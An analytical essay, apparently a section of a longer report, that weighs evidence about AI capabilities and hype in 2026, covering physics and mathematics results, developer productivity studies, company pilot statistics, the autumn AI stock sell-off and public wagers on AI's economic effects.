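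GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web, at an average cost of less than $3 a problem, and 46 when it couldn't. With search, it missed only a puzzle that no model solved, which required working backwards from a curve to the equation that produced it. Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had got several others wrong, but when they asked the experts to look again, the mistakes turned out to be in the experts' own solutions.

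Each system ran only once, so a small difference between models could be due to chance. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems with web access, and Astra solved those and three more. If the two models were equally good, there would be a one in four chance of all three problems favouring the same model. The test is much stronger evidence that both models are very good at this kind of problem than that Astra is better.

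Contamination is harder to rule out. Some of the specialists used AI tools while working out their own answers, so a few solutions may have leaked to the companies. Web access also made little difference, which suggests that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Memorisation would be a flaw in a test of pure reasoning, but a physicist who needs a calculation done doesn't care whether the model recalls a formula or looks it up.

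Progress here was quick. In *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, Chung, Gao and colleagues reported in February 2025 that their research-level problems were mostly unsolved and that the best models were of limited use to researchers. The two sets of problems differ, so their scores are not directly comparable, but "limited use" was clearly out of date twenty months later.

Models did less well on another test from October 2026. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to derive published results and to work out what would follow if the assumptions changed. The models completely solved between 49% and 68% of the derivations and, without outside help, between 19% and 74% of the problems with changed assumptions. Tools helped most of the models, but they still made conceptual errors and left out parts of arguments. Zhang and colleagues marked the parts of each answer,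 while Chandra and colleagues checked only the final number, which may explain some of the gap between the two sets of results. The final number is enough for some users, but a student who wants to understand the result also needs the argument.

Chandra and colleagues limit their result to "turn-the-crank" research problems, meaning ones that known techniques will solve. Physicists also have to build theories, decide which questions are worth asking and turn those questions into calculations. When they wrote, AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. In their experience, agents are bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard, and they dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. Chandra and colleagues say they can't quantify this, but it matches what Epoch found with its research tasks,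 which were marked systematically.

### Mathematics that a computer can check

A computer can check whether a mathematical proof is correct. A short program at the core of the proof assistant Lean verifies that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the theorem is the one they care about and that the proof adds no assumptions, but they can do this without reading every line.

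The Riemann proof was one of several major mathematical results from AI in 2026. De Toffoli and Duede mention that in May AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) records that on October 6 OpenAI announced 722 more manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem.

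The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. If true, it lets mathematicians estimate how many primes there are below a given number about as accurately as possible. Mowshowitz reprints parts of the letter in which Levent Alpöge explained how he and Claude proved it. Alpöge saw a way to combine two different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem.

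Their argument derives from one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on an easier, related hypothesis. Stepanov's method relies on multiplicity, which roughly means counting the same solution several times. Multiplicity is hard to imitate with whole numbers, but Alpöge and Claude did so with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Alpöge expected other mathematicians to "fall out of their chairs" at Claude's suggestion to use a chain of length √*X* for a sum of length *X*.

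Lean's community certified the proof, and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, then confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He confirmed both the original, which has 17 million lines of Lean, and a 76,000-line version that appeared five days later. The theorem is therefore about as certain as any result in mathematics.

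But Lean checks only the finished proof. Readers have to rely on Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude, to know how much of it was Claude's work. Marcus's objection about human guidance applies here. According to the letter, the approach was Alpöge's, and a mathematician without that idea might have made no progress with the same model. Still, the letter also says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge has a motive to praise the company's product, but few mathematicians would give away credit for the most famous proof in their field. The project seems to have taken about six weeks, since the letter's timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16.

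Expert guidance can't explain all of the year's results, either. Chandra and colleagues note that people with no formal mathematical expertise prompted some of the agents that solved open problems. A fair test of how much guidance matters would give several mathematicians and a few amateurs the same model and comparable problems, then compare how far each gets.

De Toffoli and Duede object instead that mathematicians have to trust software when a proof runs to millions of lines of code, because few people could go through it themselves. With a traditional proof, mathematicians don't have to take anyone's word that the theorem is true, because they can in principle go through the proof on their own. De Toffoli and Duede accept that many mathematicians regard formal proofs as the gold standard for certainty, but they think the large number of AI proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider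 what they want from a proof.

This is a good point about what the proof is worth to mathematicians, but it is hardly evidence that Claude is less capable than Anthropic says. The lack of understanding may also be temporary. Alpöge expected other people to simplify the argument enormously, and the later version, at 76,000 lines, is less than a hundredth as long as the original. That is still a lot to read, though, and a shorter proof isn't necessarily one that people can follow.

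### The AI effect and moved goalposts

Once a machine can do something, people tend to stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence, a habit now known as the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck described it in *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of the field. She wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple problem, critics said that it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler's version was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

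It is sometimes reasonable to decide that a task doesn't require intelligence after a machine has done it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought", and said he now realised that it didn't. He had learned that a machine can play superb chess by searching through moves and be unable to do anything else, and he said openly that he had been wrong.

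Moving the goalposts means changing the standard after the other side has met it. The best way to distinguish this from a fair narrowing of the claim is to ask whether the critic stated the new standard beforehand. Suppose a critic says in 2024 that AI won't prove a major theorem unless an expert chooses the approach. If an expert then chooses the approach and AI does the rest, the critic can fairly say the prediction was right. A critic who said only that AI would never prove a major theorem, and brings up the expert afterwards, has moved the goalposts.

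Changing a standard after a system has met it can be reasonable. Researchers noticed the misleading cues in BERT's test only after the model had done well on it, and they were right to discount the score. But anyone who changes a standard this late should admit that the system met the old one, explain what was wrong with the old one, and apply the new one to results they like as well.

De Toffoli and Duede do well by this criterion, because the demand for understanding is decades older than language models. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, many mathematicians were unhappy with a proof that nobody could check by hand. William Thurston, a leading mathematician, wrote in 1994 that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the result and reflected a desire to understand it. But this history only helps critics who were already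 making that demand.

Marcus's case is less clear. Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Marcus rebuked an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that the company aimed to have AI solve the Riemann hypothesis. The rebuke may have been warranted then, since there was very little evidence that AI could do it. But as Häggström describes it, Marcus objected to the ambition itself, regardless of how much help the AI would get. The ambition turned out to be realistic, however important Alpöge's guidance was.

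Another response to the proof was that perhaps AI solved the problem sooner than expected because the problem was easier than expected. Häggström considers this mostly "cope". It could be partly right, because some tasks that are very hard for people, such as multiplying huge numbers, are easy for machines. Nate Soares accepted the point but replied that finding much more efficient methods for building AI might then be easier than expected too. Anyone who makes this argument should also say which problems they still consider hard, because otherwise they could say the same about any problem AI solves.

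Defenders can also change the test after seeing the results. A company that tries a thousand open problems and announces only the twenty it solved has in effect done this. In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky grants that before November, people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. He thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem.

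Some evidence supports this. Häggström quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet". "Most often" is harder to confirm, and memory is unreliable. Häggström had meant to cite a 2019 post by the blogger Scott Alexander as another early mention, but found on rereading it that it was about a different problem, P versus NP.

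A standard stated in advance can still be a bad one. Hofstadter named chess in advance, and it turned out to be a poor sign of general intelligence. Proving the Riemann hypothesis might also be a poor sign of dangerous AI, if a system can prove theorems without being able to do much else. Yudkowsky answers that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. His argument is better than any that people had for chess, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas language models already write software and do physics calculations.

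It depends on how much of AI research can be tested in that way. Researchers can measure whether a new training method makes a model more accurate, but it mostly takes judgement to decide whether an experiment was worth running or what its results mean. Epoch's staff found the models weakest at such judgements. A model that mistakes its own setup error for a discovery isn't ready to run a laboratory, but a laboratory might not need it to if people still chose the questions and the models did all the work that a computer can check.

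## Evidence about economic effects

Software developers who use AI tools write much more code than those who don't, but much of the extra work doesn't reach users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that the tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. More software reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match. The tools help most at the start of the job, and people still have to do much of the later work.

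These figures would give some support to a company's claim that its tools could nearly triple developers' coding activity, but a claim that they nearly tripled the supply of new software would be hype. Of the four things a critic may call overstated, this evidence bears on usefulness. It isn't evidence that the models are bad at writing code.

### Why adoption can be slow

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) built a general theory around delays like this. They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, so they aren't predicting small effects. They reject the idea, common to utopian and dystopian forecasts, that AI is like a separate and potentially superintelligent species.

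Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan's slides of the same title classify language models as an invention and a code editor built on them as an innovation, with diffusion beginning when individuals use such products to make simple apps. Benchmarks mostly track invention. In safety-critical fields such as medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind ability, because there is a limit to how fast institutions and regulators can change. In a May 2025 follow-up, they argue that even AGI wouldn't be a milestone, since no threshold of ability would bring sudden effects.

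Electricity is the standard precedent for a new technology whose economic gains came late. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained why American factories gained little from electric motors until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened. Factory owners at first put one large motor where the steam engine had stood. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work.

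In *AI is not normal technology*, oliviahelens correctly replies that gradual effects would not show that AI resembles past technologies, because the effects of an unprecedented technology might also be gradual at first. She grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but says the real question is whether AI might transform human life more than any earlier technology. That question doesn't specify a date, so the two sides could agree about every economic figure for the next decade and still disagree about the answer.

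AI might speed up its own adoption, which challenges the theory more directly. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory, a good enough model could take over some of the testing and reviewing that now hold up software releases. Demirer and colleagues expect AI to ease such bottlenecks as it improves. If they are right, the gap between 180% and 30% should narrow, which researchers can check. Until then, the theory supports the criticism that forecasts of rapid economic change are overstated, but not the claim that the models can't do what their developers report.

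### A trial with experienced developers

METR tested AI's usefulness directly in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), it recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each job. The developers completed 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without it. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude that were among the best models then available.

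The results are easiest to compare for a job that would take 100 minutes without AI:

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

AI made the developers about 19% slower, but they still believed it had made them faster. Screen recordings showed that they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and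 it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is more certain. METR (2025) thought "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers". The trial is therefore good evidence that users exaggerate how much AI helps them, but little evidence that AI slows programmers down in general. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

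One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. The participant had also kept important or daunting tasks out of the study for fear of having to do them without AI. Another commenter suspected a search for reasons to dismiss an unwelcome result, which is understandable because the study was about people misjudging their own speed. But which tasks someone withheld is a separate matter from how fast they felt, and the problem of withheld tasks soon got worse.

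### What the follow-up changed

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who could use newer tools that carry out long stretches of work unaided. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Because both intervals include zero, neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

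METR thinks even these results are unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, possibly also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part withheld some tasks. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty without it.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes twenty hours without it and two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the long task from the experiment, the results show no saving.

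Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, rightly objected to posts that presented the 18% as a proven gain. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on which tasks and developers it considered. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but can't say by how much. The 19% slowdown remains a sound result about early 2025. A critic who cites it as evidence about late 2026 makes the same mistake as the researchers Samuel Bowman complained about, who kept quoting an old failure after newer systems had improved.

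METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it quick to build things that hardly matter, such as an interactive dashboard a project doesn't need. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

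Another way to avoid the refusals is to let everyone use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. This is evidence against the claim that newer models are no more useful than older ones, at least for a task like this. But nobody worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much either model helped.

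The largest claims come from the AI companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa estimates that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some colleagues disagree with this estimate.

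METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. This weakens the charge that AI's benefits aren't real, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

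### The claim that 95% of company pilots failed

Critics often cite a July 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab. Estrada (2025) stated in the headline of *MIT report* that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. A pilot is a small trial that a company runs before deciding whether to adopt a product.

The MIT report's wording is narrower. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes its finding that 5% of integrated pilots were "extracting millions in value", while the vast majority had "no measurable P&L impact", meaning no measurable effect on profit and loss. A pilot that saved a company $300,000 a year wouldn't be among the 5%. One that saved every employee an hour a week might not show up in the accounts, and a recent pilot might not have had time to affect them.

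The sample in MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) was small, and accounts of it differ. According to one summary, the report drew on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 leaders and more than 300 public AI projects. Another account, *MIT report*, mentions 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it amounts to two or three companies. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 16%.

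The 5% is also a share of all organisations, including those that never ran a pilot. The report found that 60% of organisations had considered specialised AI systems, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into regular use. On those figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, which would make the failure rate 75%. General chatbots did much better. Cambria Private Capital's *Crossing the GenAI Divide* reports that 80% of organisations explored them and 40% deployed them. The headline also doesn't compare AI with other new business software, which companies often try and abandon too.

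Project NANDA blamed poor integration and systems that don't learn from their users, rather than weak models. NANDA stands for "Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture", so the group had some interest in concluding that companies needed better-connected agents. The report supports criticism of anyone who promised businesses quick profits from AI in 2025, but its own explanation contradicts the claim that AI doesn't work.

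### From faster work to more output

AI could also help scientists think faster without producing many more discoveries. A biologist who now thinks of twenty ideas a week instead of five, but still tests only five, builds up a backlog of untested ideas without getting more results.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that when ideas are easy to generate, researchers have to choose which ones deserve more computing even before any reach a laboratory. That choice depends on how plausible each idea is, what resources it would take to pursue, and how much a result would reduce uncertainty. Testing may also speed up where experiments run on computers, and the paper mentions that OpenAI reports a record number of experiments per active experimenter. A claim that AI will multiply discoveries therefore needs evidence about finished research as well as ideas.

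Large gains in one occupation can also be hard to see in national figures. If software developers produced 2% of a country's output and AI made them 50% more productive in a year, national productivity would rise by only about 1%, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other causes. Mounk accepted in 2025 that the promised productivity gains had not yet appeared, and deBoer has offered a wager on economic measures. The missing gains were evidence against the claim that AI had already transformed the economy, but weaker evidence against smaller effects.

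National output can also make AI look more useful than it is. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone benefits from what runs inside, so growth from construction isn't evidence that AI is useful.

### Revenue, borrowing and the "AI bubble"

Sales of AI and of the chips that run it were growing quickly in autumn 2026. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing ahead of its share sale showed sharply rising revenue. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the chip maker Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier.

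Anthropic's revenue is evidence against the claim that nobody wants AI products. Nvidia's revenue is weaker evidence, because companies often buy chips before they know what demand will be, and Nvidia has invested in some of its own customers and backed their loans for data centres. Revenue also leaves out costs, so fast-growing sales don't show that a company is worth its share price.

People who speak of an "AI bubble" usually mean that investors have paid for future profits that won't arrive. Croucher reports that a European Central Bank review cites forecasts of about $5.5 trillion in total capital spending by America's biggest technology firms by 2030. A 10% annual return on that sum would require $550 billion in profit a year, which is more than Nvidia's total sales of about $463 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate. Some of the spending is unrelated to AI, but the comparison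 shows why investors worry. The bank also found that most of the giant cloud companies were now spending more cash than they generated and borrowing to cover the difference, although their earnings had so far broadly kept pace with expectations.

In autumn 2026, investors' doubts about whether AI spending would pay off turned into a sell-off. Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026) described these doubts in late October. On November 5 the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, linked the fall to midterm voters' support for limits on data centres. Two weeks later the index lost 10% in its worst week since 2020.

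Demand for AI helped set off the October fall, judging by the causes Lang and Uberti describe. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost 13% in a day after growth in its search advertising slowed, partly because people were using Google's AI mode. Intel lost 29% after it forecast weak sales of personal computers, partly because the AI boom had made memory chips expensive. The fall therefore doesn't prove that AI was hype all along, as many critics would conclude, because a technology can be popular and still reduce the profits of the companies that provide it.

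Interest rates also mattered, because most of the profits that investors hope for are years away. If investors want a return of 8% a year, a profit of $100 million in ten years is worth about $46 million today. If they want 9%, it is worth about $42 million. The price falls by 9% even though investors' views of the technology and the expected profit have not changed. Croucher notes that the Federal Reserve was still raising rates during the November fall and that the yield on ten-year government bonds was close to 5%. Nvidia's shares fell 23% that week despite strong sales, partly because of a crisis over its chief executive.

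The fall in share prices supports the claim that investors had overpaid, and it strengthens worries about companies that depend on borrowing. It doesn't settle either question because, as Croucher says, a lasting correction and a passing panic look alike at the time. It provides almost no evidence about what AI systems can do, since a model doesn't get worse at writing code when its maker's shares fall.

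The telecoms boom of the late 1990s ended in a similar way. Companies laid far more cable than customers then needed, and many of them went bankrupt. People eventually used the networks as demand grew, but by then the original investors had lost their money. Someone who said in 1999 that telecoms shares were overhyped was right, but would have been wrong to add that people would never need the cables.

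Casey Newton cited planned spending of $250 billion as a sign that AI was real. Defenders who count investors' enthusiasm in AI's favour must also count their retreat against it. It would be more consistent to give neither much weight and to watch customers instead. A company that cancels its AI subscription after a year of use probably didn't find the product worth the money, whereas selling AI shares reflects a changed view of their price.

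## Forecasts and wagers as tests

People who disagree about AI's economic effects can say in advance which figures would prove them wrong. If nobody says how much or by when, "AI won't change much" may be a claim or only a mood. "American unemployment will be 18% or lower on February 14, 2029" is a position, because anyone will be able to check it by looking up the rate.

A forecast needs a clearly defined event as well as a date before anyone can test it. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published nine predictions for the next twelve months in the *State of AI Report*, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the 'AGI 2027' Prediction Be Graded?"), points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could grade this prediction. LEAP, a panel of experts and "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record at prediction),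 defines AGI as a system that would beat the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. The panel's median date was 2050. The 23-year gap may be a disagreement about timing, or Benaich and the panel may be forecasting different things.

### DeBoer's offer to Scott Alexander

In February 2026, Freddie deBoer made his own doubts checkable by offering to bet the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would stay "normal" for three years. Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about two and a half years. DeBoer said he chose economic measures because they are "more-or-less objective and measurable", whereas nobody has scientifically defined AGI, so people can endlessly change what counts as AGI (quoted by the economist Arnold Kling in *AI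 and the Economy*).

DeBoer set 17 conditions, and he wins only if every one of them is true on February 14, 2029. The full list is in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a page on a prediction market, where people trade on whether events will happen and the price serves as an estimate of the probability. These are the main conditions:

| Measure | DeBoer needs |
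|---|---|
| Unemployment | 18% or lower |
| Share of people aged 25–54 in the labour force | 68% or higher |
| Real GDP | Between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level |
| Labour productivity | Growth of at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years |
| S&P 500 share index | Between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level |
| Jobs in professional and business services | A fall of at most 35% |
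| Jobs for software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers, combined | A fall of at most 45% |
| Any single official occupational category | A loss of less than half its jobs |

The other nine set limits on inflation, profit margins, inequality, the pay of graduates and computing staff, and the dominance of the five largest companies.

Alexander declined the three-year version. In his answer, quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, he said his median date for AGI was "more like early 2030s" and such large economic effects might take a few years more, but he was willing to make the same bet for 2036. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer called this a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a safer one when challenged. The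 bet was still unsettled on February 18, 2026, and the two have apparently not agreed on terms since.

Whether Alexander retreated depends on what he had said before. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034, where AGI means AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He also gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within three years of AGI's arrival. If the two are independent, the chance that AGI comes by 2027 and then spreads that fast is only about 6%, and even that might be too late to affect the figures for February 2029. He published these numbers months after deBoer's offer, so they could be an excuse. But he also points to remarks he made about *AI 2027* at the time, including that he saw only about a 20% chance of things going as fast as the scenario. DeBoer's charge therefore seems unfair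 to Alexander, though readers could reasonably take a scenario titled *AI 2027* for a forecast by the people who signed it.

People who disagree about how likely an upheaval is by a given date can bet on it at uneven odds. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of upheaval by 2029 should be willing to risk $500 to win $5,000. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a bet of this sort. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it, and otherwise loses $1,000. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period, but at these odds the bet is worth taking if he thinks the chance of such an extreme is more than one in six.

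### The chance that all 17 conditions hold

DeBoer wins his bet only if all 17 conditions hold. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all 17 holding would be 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. People trade on each condition separately in Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, where prices run from 71% for the occupational categories to 92% for the measure of income inequality. Multiplied together, the prices come to 8%.

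Yet traders who bet on the whole set in February 2026 put deBoer's chance at 61%. They evidently thought the conditions were strongly linked. In an ordinary economy nearly all of them will hold, and a shock large enough to push unemployment above 18% would probably cause several others to fail too. The chance that all 17 hold can't be higher than 71%, the chance of the least likely one, so 61% is close to the maximum.

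These prices are only a rough guide. Manifold uses play money, and one trader thought that each condition except the occupational one had at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. A trader who agrees and buys at 92% ties up the money for three years to gain less than 9%, so traders have little reason to correct the price. Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance, leaving aside the occupational condition, which he thought might have been rash.

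That condition is a flaw in the bet. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts American jobs into 22 major groups and into roughly 800 detailed occupations, and deBoer didn't say which he meant. One of his readers recognised this as a problem of multiple comparisons, because if you check enough categories, one of them will probably show an unusual change. If each category has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half its jobs in three years for reasons unconnected with AI, the chance that at least one will do so is about 55% for 800 occupations, compared with 2% for 22 groups. DeBoer could therefore lose because of one small occupation, even if the economy stayed as normal as he expected.

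### What a win or a loss would show

The other limits are so wide that deBoer could win in an economy few people would call normal. GDP could grow by 10% a year for three years, or unemployment could reach 17%. In a comment on Kling's essay, deBoer said he had to allow for catastrophes unrelated to AI, since one had pushed unemployment to 15% only a few years earlier. Wide limits are sensible protection for someone with $5,000 at stake, but they make the bet a worse test. A commenter on Manifold complained that growth just inside the limits would be unprecedented and would support Alexander's view of AI, yet deBoer would still win.

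Under Bayes' rule, a win for deBoer might be very weak evidence for his view of AI over Alexander's. Leaving aside the occupational condition, suppose that deBoer's view implies a 95% chance that all the other conditions hold, and that Alexander's slower timetable implies 85%. If deBoer won, the likelihood ratio would be 95/85, or about 1.1, in his favour. If he lost, it would be 3 in Alexander's favour, unless something other than AI, such as a war, had obviously caused the loss.

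The bet is a better test of bolder forecasts. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said in the same week as deBoer's offer that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most tasks that white-collar workers do at a computer. If a believer in that forecast gave deBoer's conditions a 30% chance of holding, a win for deBoer would count against the forecast with a likelihood ratio of more than 3. But Suleyman's deadline is August 2027, so his forecast can be checked before the bet is settled.

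A win also wouldn't establish deBoer's longer-term view. Kling expects him to win in 2029 but expects many or all of his limits to fail within six or eight years. Kling thinks that if both happened, scepticism would have been "the wrong place to stand". But someone who said only that AI's effects in the 2020s were overhyped would still have been right.

People disagree about whether bets are worth the trouble. One of deBoer's readers called a bet "a tax on bullshit", and another said that betting turns into endless arguments over definitions. One of Kling's readers pointed out that Alexander's gains or losses on any shares he owns could matter more to him than the bet. Refusing a wager is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't believe what they say. The main benefit of betting is that the bettors have to write down what they expect.

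People who write down a forecast may still choose the wrong thing to measure. In May 2025, *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025) set terms for a crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt wins $25,000 if at least two of three things happen: OpenAI's annual revenue is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in some quarter. Otherwise he pays $5,000. By autumn 2026, Nvidia's and Anthropic's sales were far above these limits, so he has in effect lost. The paper also records that Remmelt thought a crash would most plausibly hit investment, while subscription revenue mostly held up. AI shares did fall sharply that autumn, but the terms didn't cover share prices.

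### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus made a bet that concerns ability instead of the economy. His opponent is Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, announced the terms on December 30, 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

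1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or with a non-expert user.
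7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition.
10. Turn mathematical proofs from the published literature into a form that a computer can check.

The systems may be partly tailored to each task, but ten unrelated programs wouldn't count. A panel of judges decides, and it can credit AI with a task nobody has attempted if success was feasible at a modest cost, say a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus and Brundage softened the last task after a mathematician raised concerns. AI now has to convert 20 out of 20 papers, or close to that, and the papers rely only on mathematics already in computer-checked libraries.

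If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one Brundage chooses. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he is more than 91% sure of winning, while Marcus only has to be 9% sure. Marcus asked readers in a note not to infer his confidence from the odds, which is fair, because someone certain of winning will also accept generous terms. An early forecast in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

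Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor judged this correct and thought AI could perhaps do the reading task. By late 2026 AI had come closer to doing several of the other tasks, though mostly not in the exact form the bet requires.

- *Games.* In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an AI forecaster reports that Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours in June. That game is more than twenty years old. In the newer *Slay the Spire 2*, agents with specially built software won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one.
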